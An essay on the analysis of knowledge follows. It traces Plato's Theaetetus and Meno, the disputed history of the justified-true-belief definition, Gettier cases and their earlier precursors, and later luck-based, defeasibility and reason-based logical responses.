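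It also starts a regress. If knowing something requires knowing an account of it, then knowing the account requires knowing a further account, and so on. Hennig, in *Meta Logou in Plato's Theaetetus*, tries to avoid the regress by defining one kind of knowledge in terms of another. On this proposal, knowledge is true belief that comes from the successful and proper exercise of a rational capacity. Knowing how to reason would come first and would not itself need an account. Hennig's proposal resembles Nawar's view that the jurors lack knowledge because their belief is not their own achievement, but Socrates proposes nothing like it in these pages.

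Scholars disagree about whether Plato thought the definition could be saved. Rowe (2009), in *The Theaetetus, and the preferred Socratic–Platonic account of knowledge*, holds that true belief with a *logos* is the account Plato preferred all along. Patramanis thinks the impasse is genuine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a third group Unitarians because they think Plato's doctrines stayed much the same throughout his life. They suggest that he left out the Forms to show that no definition can succeed without them. Plato uses similar formulas with approval in other dialogues, which supports Rowe's view. But nobody in the *Theaetetus* answers the circularity objection, and it isn't obvious how bringing in the Forms would answer it, since one would presumably have to know them.

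### Understanding or justification?

Modern philosophers often translate *logos* as justification, which turns Theaetetus's third definition of knowledge into justified true belief. Burnyeat argued that this misses what Plato meant. On his view, as Nawar reports it, knowing something in Plato's sense requires understanding it, which includes having a suitable explanation of it. That is why Plato asks for reasoning about the cause in the *Meno* and looks for an explanatory account in the last part of the *Theaetetus*.

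Wolfsdorf illustrates the difference between justification and explanation with a story from Plato's *Apology*. The oracle at Delphi declared that nobody was wiser than Socrates. If the oracle always tells the truth, Socrates has an excellent reason to believe this, but he cannot explain it, and it baffles him because he does not think he is wise. *Explanation in the Epistemology of the Meno* goes further than Burnyeat and argues that ideas of justification do not belong in a reading of the *Meno*. The example of the pupil who misspells "Theodorus" also supports Burnyeat. If a good teacher has written out "Theaetetus" for him, the pupil has every reason to believe his spelling is correct, yet Socrates still denies that he knows.

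Gail Fine is the best-known defender of the comparison with justified true belief. She does not dispute that Plato wanted an explanation, and in *Knowledge and belief in Republic V–VII* she describes knowledge in the *Meno* as true belief bound by "an explanatory account". But according to Dutant (2015), in *The Legend of the Justified True Belief Analysis*, Fine (2004) argues in *Knowledge and True Belief in the Meno* that Plato is still defining knowledge, not understanding. Fine has also replied to scholars who objected that Plato's examples of what people know are things, such as the sun or Theaetetus, while the modern definition is about facts. She takes Plato's standard for an account to be so demanding that a belief with an account cannot be based on anything false.

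An explanation can serve as a justification. As Wolfsdorf notes, the reasoning that shows the boy why the diagonal is the right length also gives him good reason to believe that it is. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether Plato would have accepted a justification that explained nothing. Plato's eyewitness has an excellent reason to believe that Callias took the money, but seeing him take it does not explain why he did. The same is true of the man who has walked to Larissa. These two cases fit Fine's reading better, while the geometry lesson and the spelling pupil fit Burnyeat's.

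Neither side should equate a *logos* with justification as most philosophers now use the word. Jurors who have weighed the evidence fairly are justified in that sense, so if a *logos* were only that, Socrates's example would have refuted the third definition before Theaetetus proposed it. A justified belief can be false, but as Dutant points out, nobody can explain why something is so unless it is so. A true belief with such an explanation has a connection to the truth that a merely justified one may lack.

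### Was there ever a traditional definition?

In 1963 the American philosopher Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper arguing that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. In a footnote quoted in Verhaegh's *Justified True Belief* (2025), he suggested that Plato was apparently considering such a definition in the *Theaetetus* (at 201) and had "perhaps" accepted it in the *Meno* (at 98). Other writers soon dropped these qualifications. OpenStax's *Knowledge*, a current textbook chapter, credits Plato with the justified true belief account and calls it traditional.

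Dutant calls this story a legend. If philosophers had defined knowledge as justified true belief for over two thousand years, we would expect to find the definition stated often, but people who tell the story usually cite only Plato, Kant and Bertrand Russell. It would also be strange that so few readers of the *Theaetetus* noticed the problem Gettier raised, since the jury passage comes so close to it. Roderick Chisholm, one of the philosophers Gettier was criticising, proposed the definition as his own in the 1950s. He called it "common" in 1966 and "traditional" only in 1977.

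Earlier textbooks support Dutant. Verhaegh looked at nine English-language introductions to the theory of knowledge from 1899 to 1959 and found that they rarely tried to define knowledge. Many philosophers of the time thought that knowing was not a kind of believing, and cited Plato as their authority. As late as 1949, A. D. Woozley called this the traditional view. A. J. Ayer had proposed something close to the modern definition in 1947, and in 1952 Gilbert Ryle called it a "vogue" and added that Socrates and Theaetetus "show no signs of having heard of it". Scholars began to find the definition in Plato only in the mid-1950s.

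Antognazza (2014), in *The Benefit to Philosophy of the Study of Its History*, traces the older view to Plato's *Republic*, which treats knowledge and opinion as different powers with different objects. She argues that even if Plato did consider justified true belief in the *Theaetetus*, the *Republic* had far more influence on later Platonists, and she finds a similar division in Aristotle, the Stoics, Descartes and Locke. Dutant instead proposes that most philosophers took knowledge to be belief with a mark that only true beliefs can have and that an attentive person can always recognise, such as Descartes's clear and distinct perception. On this definition, a belief with the mark cannot be true by luck, but it is difficult to find any beliefs that have the mark.

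There is some evidence on the other side. The *Meno* says that true opinions *become* knowledge when they are tied down, which is hard to reconcile with a difference in kind. Wedgwood argues that the *Republic* only seems to disagree, because Plato sometimes uses *doxa* for belief in general and sometimes for belief that falls short of knowledge. Kant defined knowledge as assent on grounds that are both subjectively and objectively sufficient, and Andrew Chignell denies that such grounds guarantee truth. Russell called a similar definition "traditional" in 1948, fifteen years before Gettier's paper. Dutant also discusses the philosopher al-Fārābī (c. 872–951), who listed six conditions for absolute certainty, the last of which was that the others hold "essentially, not accidentally". He was evidently concerned with something like accidental truth a thousand years before Gettier, although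 his other conditions, such as that the truth be necessary and eternal, are much stricter than justification.

These few scattered and disputed cases do not add up to a tradition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* now calls the supposedly traditional definition "a bit of a convenient fiction". Plato did examine a definition of the same form, true belief plus something else, but he rejected every version he tried in the *Theaetetus*. What he had in mind as the addition was probably more demanding than the justification Gettier showed to be insufficient.

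## Can a belief be justified and still be true by accident?

Yes, as long as justified beliefs can be false. A careful person may follow good evidence that happens to be misleading, yet still form a true belief because of something she knows nothing about. Gettier (1963) gave two examples in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* Philosophers now call any belief a *Gettier case* if it is justified and true but seems not to be knowledge because its truth is lucky.

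Gettier attacked the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. He thought his counterexamples also worked against Chisholm's version, which required "adequate evidence", and Ayer's, which required "the right to be sure".

### Ten coins and a Ford

Both stories rely on two assumptions that Gettier states first. One is that a person can be justified in believing something false. The other is that if a person is justified in believing one thing, sees that it entails another, and believes the other for that reason, then the person is justified in believing that too.

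In the first story, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He therefore believes that Jones will get the job and has ten coins in his pocket, and he deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true, and he is justified in believing it. But he does not know it, because its truth depends on the number of coins in his own pocket, which he has never counted.

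Gettier's other story avoids a possible objection to the first, that by "the man who will get the job" Smith simply means Jones, in which case his belief is false and the story proves nothing. In this one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, since Jones has owned one for as long as Smith can remember and has just offered him a lift in one. Smith has no idea where his friend Brown is. An either-or statement is true if at least one half of it is true, so Smith can start from "Jones owns a Ford" and validly deduce that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. He does the same with Boston and Brest-Litovsk, having picked all three places at random, and believes all three results. But Jones no longer owns a Ford and is driving a rented car, and by coincidence Brown is in Barcelona. The Barcelona statement is therefore true, and Smith has good evidence for it, but all of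 that evidence concerns the half that is false.

Someone who wants to keep the definition can reject either assumption. Suppose we say that Smith was never justified in believing that Jones would get the job, because Jones was not going to get it. Then two applicants could hear the same assurance from equally trustworthy presidents, and only one of them would be justified, because the other president later changed his mind. Most philosophers find this consequence unacceptable. Michael Williams, quoted in Hauptli's *Supplement to Lectures on Gettier's "Is JTB Knowledge?"* (2013), thinks that earlier philosophers would have accepted it willingly. They took geometry as their model, and a belief deduced from self-evident truths cannot be false. On Williams's view, Gettier's problem could arise only after philosophers began to count well-supported but uncertain beliefs as knowledge.

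Rejecting the other assumption is easier but achieves less. Perhaps Smith's evidence about the Ford does not justify a belief that mentions Brown. That would deal with Gettier's own cases, but not with the many others that involve no deduction.

### Mirages, mist and stopped clocks

Philosophers described such cases long before Gettier's paper, but for different purposes. In one that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, people looking for water on a hot day think they see some ahead. They are seeing a mirage, but when they reach the spot they find water under a rock. The Buddhist philosopher Dharmottara gave this example around 770, in a commentary on the earlier philosopher Dharmakīrti. Dharmakīrti had explained knowledge as awareness that does not let us down when we act on it. Taken at face value, this means that a belief is knowledge if acting on it succeeds. The travellers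 do get their water, so the example is a problem for that view, which is different from the one Gettier attacked.

Philosophers of the Nyāya school, an Indian tradition known for its work on logic and knowledge, discussed a man who sees mist on a hill, takes it for smoke, and correctly concludes that there is a fire there. Das (2021), in *Gaṅgeśa on Epistemic Luck*, explains that this case brought two of their views into conflict. Many of them held that any true awareness other than memory is a case of coming to know something, which implies that the man comes to know about the fire. But they also held that we come to know things only through causes that could not have produced a mistake, which implies that he doesn't come to know about it. Earlier members of the school seem to have denied him knowledge, since a good inference from smoke to fire requires real smoke. The twelfth-century philosopher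 Śrīharṣa, a critic of the school, used cases like this against its definitions.

Gaṅgeśa, a fourteenth-century member of the school, held that the man on the hill does know there is a fire. On Das's reading, he thought that events further back in the chain of causes make no difference. The same reasoning covers someone who is accidentally told the truth by a liar. The liar says there is a pot in the next room, believing there is none, but there is one, so his hearer ends up with a true belief. Other scholars doubt that Gaṅgeśa would have said that the hearer knows, though Das finds little support for their view in the text.

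Gaṅgeśa was asking about the moment of finding something out, which Das warns is not quite the same as asking who knows what. Still, Gaṅgeśa's answer shows that an expert can think hard about these cases without sharing Gettier's verdict. A few modern philosophers also disagree with Gettier. *Combating anti anti-luck epistemology* discusses one of them, Stephen Hetherington, who holds that people in Smith's position do know, but only by luck.

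In Europe, the fourteenth-century logician Peter of Mantua imagined someone watching Plato run. The onlooker mistakes Plato for Socrates and so firmly believes that Socrates is running. Socrates is in fact running, but in Rome. Peter stresses how firmly the onlooker believes this, in a passage quoted by Boh (1985) in *Belief, Justification, and Knowledge*. The firmness matters because, as Hilpinen (2017) explains in *Sed ubi Socrates currit?*, medieval philosophers commonly took knowledge to be firmly held true belief, and they used such examples to argue that it must be something more. Some added a condition about how the person had acquired the belief, and others about how well she could answer objections later. Peter does not say whether the onlooker had good reason to take one man for the other, but if the two men looked alike, this is a Gettier case.

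Bertrand Russell's two examples are the closest to Gettier's. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), he described a man who believes that the late Prime Minister's surname began with a B. This is true, because the late Prime Minister was Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman, but the man infers it from a false belief, as in Gettier's cases, because he thinks the late Prime Minister was Arthur Balfour. In *Human Knowledge* (1948), Russell added a man who looks at a stopped clock at the moment when it happens to be right.

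Russell told the clock story alongside one about an optimist who is convinced that his lottery ticket will win, and is right. He used both examples only to show that a true belief may not be knowledge. The man looking at the clock has an excellent reason for his belief and the optimist has no good one, but this difference did not matter for Russell's purpose, because he was not asking whether good reasons would be enough for knowledge. He had come close to that question in 1912, when, as Verhaegh notes, he briefly considered defining knowledge as true belief validly deduced from true or known premises, then gave up the idea.

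Dutant adds two cases from the Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong. In one, a man with a constant ringing in his ears thinks he hears the doorbell just as somebody rings it. Given so many examples, Gettier cannot have been the first to notice that a reasonable belief can be true by luck. But he used such examples in a new way, to argue against defining knowledge as justified true belief.

### Bad luck, then good luck

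Zagzebski (1994), in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, gives a method for producing as many of these cases as one likes:

1. Take a belief with as much justification as knowledge requires.
2. Suppose that through bad luck it is false.
3. Now add some good luck, unconnected with the justification, that makes the belief true after all.

In Zagzebski's example, a woman called Mary comes home and sees a man she takes to be her husband in his usual chair, fifteen feet away in rather dim light. Her eyesight is good enough to recognise him in these conditions, and she has done so many times. But this time the man is her husband's brother, who looks a lot like him and who, as far as she knows, is in Australia. Her belief that her husband is in the living room is justified but false. The example becomes a Gettier case if her husband is on the other side of the room, where she can't see him,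 because her belief is then true.

The method also produces cases involving careful experts. A physician, Dr Jones, diagnoses a patient with a virus. All the patient's symptoms fit that virus and no other known one, and a blood test has found very high levels of the right antibodies. In fact an unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and the antibodies are left over from an old infection, because this patient's body keeps them for unusually long. So far the diagnosis is false. Now suppose the patient caught the diagnosed virus again a day or two ago, too recently to have affected the symptoms or the blood test. The diagnosis is then true, but the new infection that makes it true produced none of the evidence for it.

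This requires only a small gap between justification and truth, so that a belief can be justified without being true. Zagzebski concludes that no definition of knowledge as true belief plus something else can succeed while the gap remains. Her method fits some cases less well. She also applies it to the well-known driver who looks at the one real barn in a district full of fake ones, but nothing misleads him about that barn, and it is hard to find the step at which his belief was false.

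Mary is an eyewitness, so seeing something for oneself does not rule out this kind of accident, as the case of the thief with the identical twin suggested. Socrates could accept this, because he says that the jurors need to have seen the crime, not that seeing it is always enough.

### "Not at all accidental"

If luck is what keeps Smith, Mary and Dr Jones from knowing, the obvious response is to define knowledge so that it excludes luck, as Peter Unger did in 1968. On his analysis, quoted in Yamada's *Getting It Right By Accident* (2011), a person knows something at a given time if and only if it is then "not at all accidental" that he is right about it. Unger did not mention justification. It seems to be left out because a person with no reason for his belief will usually be right only by accident.

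An accident rules out knowledge only if it is accidental that the person is right. A man can know about a car crash even though the crash was an accident. Unger described an employee who happens to walk past his employer's office and overhears that he is going to lose his job. It is an accident that he found out, but given that he heard his employer say it, it is no accident that he is right.

Yamada accepts that a person who knows something cannot be right about it by accident, but hesitates to accept that anyone who is right, and not by accident, has knowledge. There is reason to doubt it. Suppose that on Monday a boy believes, because of his horoscope, that a letter will come for him on Tuesday. His aunt reads his diary and, to spare him disappointment, makes sure that one arrives. Because of her, he is not right by accident, but he hardly *knew* on Monday that the letter would come.

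The part that Yamada accepts has wide support. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* collects statements from several philosophers that lucky guesses are not knowledge, and one of them, Matthias Steup, calls the general principle uncontroversial. This does not show whether people outside philosophy agree about particular cases. Unger also leaves "accidental" unexplained, and his analysis gives little help with hard cases unless we have an independent way of telling when a person is right by accident. Without one, we would have to decide whether Mary knows before we could say whether she was right by accident.

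### Lucky evidence and lucky truth

Duncan Pritchard's book *Epistemic Luck* (2005) generalizes the point about the employee by distinguishing two kinds of luck. *Evidential* luck is luck in getting one's evidence. *Veritic* luck, a term Pritchard took from Mylan Engel, is luck in being right given one's evidence and how one used it. Pritchard thinks that veritic luck prevents knowledge and evidential luck does not.

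Robert Nozick's example of harmless luck fits Plato's robbery case well. The outlaw Jesse James is riding away from a robbery when his mask slips, and a bystander recognises his face from the wanted posters. She is very lucky to see his face, but having seen it in good light and at close range, she is not lucky to be right about who he is. Most eyewitnesses to a robbery also get their evidence by chance, and Socrates plainly does not think this stops them from knowing what happened.

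Smith's luck is different. Given what the president told him and the coins he counted, he was right only because of coins he had never thought about. Das places the man who mistakes mist for smoke in the same group.

The stopped clock shows that the two kinds of luck can be hard to tell apart. The man is lucky to have looked at the clock when he did, which sounds like luck in getting evidence. But he relied on the position of the hands, which would have been the same whatever the time was. So he is also lucky to be right, given what he relied on, and this second kind of luck prevents him from knowing the time. The bystander differs from him because the face she relied on would have looked different if someone else had been the robber.

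### Is Plato's jury already a Gettier case?

Dutant counts the jury in the *Theaetetus* among the forerunners of Gettier's cases. Like Burnyeat, he sees nothing in the passage to suggest that the jurors' belief is unjustified. Socrates says that the orators have persuaded them justly and that even the best jurors can be in this position. Such a juror could presumably give an account of his verdict if asked. He might say that two neighbours with no grudge against Callias swore they saw him leave the house with the money.

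Zagzebski's method produces a Gettier case here without changing anything Socrates says. Suppose the neighbours saw Callias's brother, carrying money of his own, and Callias had taken the stolen money an hour earlier, when nobody was looking. The juror's belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but he does not know that Callias did it. Dutant suggests a similar trial in which a jury rightly clears a defendant because of testimony that seems reliable but is false. The accidental truth-teller from the Indian discussions could be a prosecutor who invents evidence against a man he believes is innocent but who is in fact guilty.

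The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the opposite view. In its version, a lawyer uses sophistry to talk the jurors into a belief that happens to be true, and they don't know because their belief has too little support. Hauptli reports Steup's distinction between a *lucky guess*, a belief that was unlikely to be true given the believer's evidence, and a *lucky truth*, a belief that was unlikely to be true given the facts. Justification rules out lucky guesses but not lucky truths. The Encyclopedia's jurors have made something like a lucky guess, so their lack of justification can explain why they don't know. We can't explain Smith's ignorance that way, because his belief is a lucky truth.

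An example can show more than its author used it to prove. Russell used his stopped clock only to show that true belief is not enough for knowledge, but it is also a Gettier case. So the fact that Socrates brings in the jury only to refute the definition of knowledge as true belief is little evidence that he wasn't thinking of justified jurors.

A better reason for denying that the jury is a Gettier case is that nothing in Plato's story has to go wrong. The neighbours may have seen Callias take the money and told the court honestly, and the jurors may have believed them for that reason. In that case there is no bad luck for good luck to cancel, and it is hard to find anything accidental in the jurors' being right. Socrates still denies that they know, because they did not see the crime, whereas no one thinks that first-hand evidence alone would have let Smith know who was getting the job.

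The orators might seem to make the jurors' being right a matter of luck again, since the other side might have hired the better one. Whether this luck is harmful depends on what the jurors relied on, which Plato does not tell us. If they believed the better speaker because he spoke better, they could easily have convicted an innocent man in the same way, so they were lucky to be right. If they relied on the neighbours, and the speech only made them pay attention, then the choice of speaker affected only whether they took in good evidence, and their luck was as harmless as that of the bystander who saw the mask slip.

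The passage as written is not a Gettier case, because it applies equally to jurors who were badly persuaded and jurors who were honestly informed. But it leaves room for one if the jurors can give an account of their verdict and "account" means only the reasons they would offer. If an account must also be correct, as Fine thinks Plato required, then the juror who cites the mistaken neighbours has a true belief without an account.

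Socrates would have had a stronger argument if he had described the Gettier jury, which convicts the right man because of a mistaken identification. Almost everyone will agree that these jurors don't know that the man did it, so Socrates would not have needed the premise about eyewitnesses. But the jurors have good reasons as well as a true belief, so Theaetetus could not have answered simply by adding good reasons to his definition.

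## What makes a reason the right reason?

A good reason does not give a person knowledge unless her belief is based on it. John Turri imagines two jurors, Miss Knowit and Miss Not, who have both paid close attention throughout the trial of Mr Mansour. Both have the same strong evidence that he is guilty, and both believe that he is. Miss Knowit believes it because of the evidence, but Miss Not believes it because of how he looks.

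Gettier's Smith has a different problem. He relies on his evidence about the Ford as a sensible person would, so the fault must lie in the evidence or in what he infers from it. The early replies to Gettier tried to identify the fault.

### No false steps

Smith infers his conclusion about the Ford and Barcelona from the false belief that Jones owns a Ford. In 1963, the year of Gettier's paper, Michael Clark proposed that a person knows something only if all her grounds for believing it are true, along with her grounds for those grounds, and so on. By this standard, Smith lacks knowledge in both of Gettier's stories. So does the juror who convicts Callias because the neighbours mistook his brother for him, since that juror relies on the false claim that they saw Callias leave with the money.

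But some people are right by luck without reasoning from anything false. In a well-known example from Keith Lehrer, Nogot drives a Ford to the office and shows Smith papers saying that he owns it. Smith infers that Nogot owns a Ford, and from this that somebody in the office does. Nogot is lying and doesn't own a Ford, but another colleague, Havit, does. Richard Feldman later described a more cautious Smith, who starts only from the belief that someone in the office has driven a Ford in front of him and shown him such papers. He concludes directly from this that somebody in the office owns a Ford. Both beliefs are true, but he still doesn't seem to know the second.

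A defender of Clark's condition can answer that the cautious Smith silently assumes the papers are genuine. That is plausible, but people silently assume many things. A juror who believes an honest witness may also assume that the presiding magistrate is sober, and it would be strange if the juror failed to know about the robbery because the magistrate had been drinking. The defender therefore has to say which silent assumptions matter. It would be circular to say that they are the ones whose falsity makes the belief true only by luck, because Clark's condition was supposed to explain that luck.

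### Knowledge from a false premise

Clark's condition also seems to exclude too much. Suppose Smith has good evidence that Nogot owns a Ford and equally good evidence that Havit does. One of these grounds is false, but the other is enough to justify his belief that one of the two men owns a Ford. This suggests a weaker condition, which rules out only false grounds that the justification depends on.

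Ted Warfield argued in 2005 that a person can know a conclusion even when a premise indispensable to it is false. A speaker counts 53 people at his talk and concludes that his 100 handouts will be enough. There are really 52, because one person changed seats and he counted them twice. His conclusion depends on a false premise, yet he surely knows that he has enough handouts. In the same way, a juror who counts seven witnesses against Callias when there were six can know that there was more than one.

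One reply is that the speaker's knowledge rests on the true belief that there are about 53 people in the room, which is close to his false one. This reply fits most of the standard examples, which involve counting something or reading a watch. It is less convincing as a description of how the speaker reasoned, since he may have thought only of the number 53.

The handout case differs from the Ford case in how much depends on the mistake. With 47 copies to spare, a miscount of one makes no difference. But without his mistake about Jones, Smith has no reason at all to believe that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. A false premise is therefore often only a sign of the underlying fault, which is that the evidence is no longer connected to the facts.

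### Truths that would undermine the reason

Lehrer and Thomas Paxson attributed the fault to facts the believer doesn't know. In their 1969 paper, they defined most knowledge as *undefeated* justified true belief. A *defeater* is a truth that would remove a person's justification if she added it to her evidence. If Smith learned that Nogot owned no Ford, he would no longer have good reason to think that anybody in the office owned one. The same is true of the cautious Smith, although he never relied on a falsehood. The requirement that knowledge be undefeated resembles Plato's tether in the *Meno*, except that the belief must withstand truths the believer may never learn.

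The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* distinguishes defeaters that are facts outside the believer's mind from defeaters within it. A juror who has heard that the chief witness is a liar may no longer be justified in believing him. If the witness is a liar but the juror hasn't heard this, the juror's belief can stay justified, but the fact may still prevent him from knowing.

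The difficulty is that a truth can be misleading. Lehrer and Paxson's main example, like Plato's, concerns an eyewitness to a theft. A professor sees Tom Grabit, a student, steal a book from the library. He doesn't know that Tom's mother has said the thief was Tom's twin brother John. If he learned that she had said so, he would have reason to doubt what he saw. But she is a pathological liar. Lehrer and Paxson think that the professor knows Tom took the book, and that her lie should make no difference.

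Lehrer and Paxson therefore added a condition, which *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Lehrer & Paxson's "Knowledge"* (2013) quotes. A truth defeats a person's justification only if she is justified in believing that it is false. Smith is justified in believing that Nogot owns a Ford, so the fact that Nogot owns none defeats Smith's justification. But the professor has no grounds for any belief about what Mrs Grabit has said, so the fact that she said it does not defeat the professor's justification.

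This left a loophole. The professor might have good reason to believe, wrongly, that he was born in Miami. The statement "I was not born in Miami, and Mrs Grabit said that it was John" would then be true, and it would shake his belief about Tom. He would also be justified in thinking it false, because he would be justified in thinking its first half false. It would therefore count as a defeater, although his birthplace has nothing to do with the theft.

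Lehrer and Paxson closed the loophole by adding a condition. If a consequence of a statement would also undermine the justification, the statement is a defeater only if the person is justified in believing that consequence false as well. The combined statement entails "Mrs Grabit said that it was John", which would also undermine the professor's justification. The professor has no grounds for thinking this false, so the combined statement is not a defeater.

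A story by Jack Crumley, which Hauptli also quotes, raises a problem even for this definition. You watch two friends get married by a priest you know well. Unknown to everyone there, the bishop has gone mad and denounced the priest as a fraud. Crumley thinks you still know your friends are married. But since you know the priest well, you are presumably justified in believing that no bishop has denounced him. If so, the denunciation meets all of Lehrer and Paxson's conditions and wrongly counts as a defeater. Similarly, under their definition, their professor keeps his knowledge despite Mrs Grabit's lie only because he knows so little about her. If he had known her well enough to be confident that she had said no such thing, he would no longer count as knowing what he saw.

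Crumley suggests that a defeater is misleading if further evidence would restore the original justification, as learning of the bishop's madness would. A new justification for the same belief is not enough. If Smith learned that Nogot has no Ford and then that Havit has one, he would again be justified in believing that somebody in the office owns a Ford, but his justification would now come from Havit. If that counted, the truth about Nogot would be a misleading defeater, and Smith would have known all along. The approach still has supporters, and *Defeasibility and gettierization a reminder* argues that critics have neglected or misunderstood parts of it.

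On this approach, a jury's knowledge depends partly on what the litigants left out, which gives some force to Socrates's complaint about the water-clock. The inconvenient facts would still exist if the hearing were longer, but the jurors would be more likely to hear both the misleading ones and the answers to them.

### The logic of adequate reasons

Egré, Marty and Renne (2014), in *Knowledge, Justification, and Reason-Based Belief*, hold that Gettier refuted one understanding of "justified" and left another standing. They devised a simple logic to keep the two apart. It has these expressions:

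- r:p means that r is a reason to believe p, or that r *supports* p.
- r on its own means that r is an *adequate* reason.
- Bp means that the person believes p.
- Br means that the person believes r to be adequate, or *accepts* r.

An adequate reason does more than support a belief, since it is also connected to the facts in the way that knowledge needs. Egré and colleagues do not define this connection, and they admit that a definition might turn out to be circular. They do insist that an adequate reason supports only truths. With "→" for "if … then" and "¬" for "not", their main principles are:

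- *Adequacy*: r:p → (r → p). If r supports p and r is adequate, then p is true.
- *Reasons to beliefs*: r:p → (Br → Bp). If r supports p and the person accepts r, then she believes p.
- *Closure*: r:(p → q) → (r:p → r:q). If r supports both "if p then q" and p, then it supports q.
- *Necessitation*: every reason supports everything that the logic can prove.
- *Consistency*: Bp → ¬B¬p. Nobody believes both a statement and its negation.

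The rest is ordinary logic, plus a rule that anyone who believes a statement also believes any statement provably equivalent to it.

Justified true belief in p can now mean either of two things. *Internal* justified true belief is r:p and Br and p, while *external* justified true belief is r:p and Br and r. In both, the person believes p because she accepts a reason that supports it. The internal version adds only that p is true, whereas the external version adds that the reason is adequate, from which the truth of p follows by Adequacy.

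Gettier's second story separates them. Let p be "Jones owns a Ford", q be "Brown is in Barcelona", and r be Smith's evidence about Jones and his car. The symbol "∨" means "or". In the story, r:p, Br, ¬p and q all hold. The derivation goes as follows:

1. p → (p ∨ q) is a truth of logic, because an either-or statement is true if its first half is.
2. So r:(p → (p ∨ q)), by Necessitation.
3. So r:(p ∨ q), from step 2 and r:p, by Closure.
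4. So B(p ∨ q), from step 3 and Br, by Reasons to beliefs.
5. p ∨ q is true, because q is.
6. So Smith has internal justified true belief in p ∨ q, because r:(p ∨ q), Br and p ∨ q all hold.
7. If r were adequate, p would be true, by Adequacy and r:p. But p is false, so r is not adequate.
8. So r does not give Smith external justified true belief in p ∨ q.

Egré and colleagues propose that a person knows something if and only if she has external justified true belief in it for at least one reason. On their account, Smith does not know that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, unless he has another, adequate reason to believe it.

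Step 7 works because adequacy belongs to a reason as a whole. Smith's evidence supports the truth p ∨ q, but it also supports the falsehood p, so it is not an adequate reason at all. The mistaken neighbours' testimony fails in the same way, because it supports the false claim that they saw Callias leave with the money. If the neighbours really did see him and the jurors accept their word for that reason, the logic allows the testimony to be adequate. In that case, the jurors would know that Callias took the money, which Socrates denies.

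Adequacy is easier to see in terms of *possible worlds*, complete ways that things might be. Each reason leaves some worlds open and excludes the others. It supports p if p is true in every world it leaves open, and it is adequate if the actual world is among the worlds it leaves open. So whatever an adequate reason supports is true. Smith's evidence is inadequate because it leaves open only worlds in which Jones owns a Ford, and the actual world isn't one of those.

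Egré and colleagues also want to allow for *veridical* reasons, which support only truths but may still be inadequate. They have in mind cases such as the driver who sees the one real barn among fakes. In the possible-worlds picture, the difference between veridical and adequate reasons is very slight. An inadequate reason excludes the actual world, so it supports at least one falsehood, namely that the actual world is among those it leaves open. It can count as veridical only if the formal language cannot express any such falsehood.

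The logic has two other awkward consequences. Since every reason supports every provable statement, anyone who accepts a single reason believes every truth of logic. A shorter conference version, Egré, Marty and Renne's *Knowledge, Justification and Reason-Based Belief*, avoids this by requiring the person to believe that the reason supports the statement. The second consequence appears in an example from Warfield, in which someone reads 2:58 on her watch when it is 2:56 and concludes that she isn't late for a meeting at seven. Under this logic, her reason is inadequate because it supports a falsehood about the time, so she does not know that she is on time.

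Egré and colleagues are reluctant to accept this verdict. They suggest that she might reason from "it is around 2:58", which is true, or that only some of the statements a reason supports may be relevant to whether it is adequate. They would not make the same allowance if the watch had read six o'clock. This seems sensible, but once adequacy depends on which statements are relevant, the logic no longer settles whether she knows, because the axioms don't specify how large an error to tolerate.

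### Mixed reasons

A person may believe the same thing for both an adequate reason and an inadequate one. In an example that Egré and colleagues take from Timothy Williamson, a woman with excellent eyesight sees someone in the distance who must be either Tweedledee or Tweedledum. She can't tell which, but a friend has told her that Tweedledum is abroad, so she believes that it is Tweedledee when it is actually Tweedledum.

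Let p be "it is Tweedledee", q be "it is Tweedledum", s be what she sees and r be what her friend told her. Then s:(p ∨ q) and r:p hold, and by Closure r also supports p ∨ q. She accepts both reasons, but only s is adequate. She knows that it is one or the other if knowledge requires only one adequate reason, but not if every reason she accepts for the conclusion must be adequate. Egré and colleagues call the stricter condition "no inadequate lemmas", after Clark's ban on false steps.

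Egré and colleagues consider a mathematical case that might favour the stricter condition. Someone proves that a particular number of the form 2ⁿ − 1 is prime. Later she comes to believe that all such numbers are prime, which is false, since 2¹¹ − 1 is 2,047, or 23 times 89. She now has both a proof and a bad reason for believing that her number is prime. They think she still knows that it is prime, because she could fall back on the proof if she discovered her mistake. They call the stricter state "robust knowledge" and regard it as better to have, but they do not think ordinary knowledge requires it.

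In the hardest case Egré and colleagues consider, a woman has many more bad reasons than good ones for believing that a department has a logician. An official document gives her an adequate reason to believe that one of the department's twenty members is a logician. She also believes that each of the first nineteen people on the list is a logician, because she misunderstands what each of them works on. Egré and colleagues concede that it may be hard to say she knows that the department has a logician, but they are inclined to say so.

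Suppose a woman has twenty reasons for a belief, one a document and the other nineteen mistaken. Whether she has knowledge seems to depend on which reasons her belief rests on, not on how many are mistaken. If the document alone would keep her convinced, the mistakes do little harm. If she barely noticed the document and the mistakes convinced her, it is much harder to credit her with knowledge. The logic can't distinguish these two cases, because Br shows that a person accepts a reason but not whether her belief rests on it.

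### The lawyer and the tarot cards

*Basing* is the relation between a belief and the reasons for which a person actually holds it. Silva and Oliveira, in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, distinguish having justification to believe something from justifiedly believing it. A person can have justification for a belief that she does not hold. Miss Not believes that Mansour is guilty and has justification to believe it, but she does not justifiedly believe it.

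Lehrer challenged this way of thinking in 1971 with a story about a superstitious lawyer. In one version, a detective shows the lawyer on Tuesday that his client could not have obtained the murder weapon. The lawyer knows the facts the proof relies on and sees that they entail his client's innocence, but he is so emotionally invested in the case that he still believes the man is guilty. On Wednesday a fortune-teller's tarot cards indicate that the client is innocent. The lawyer has complete faith in the cards, so he now believes his client is innocent, and he defends him in public by repeating the detective's proof.

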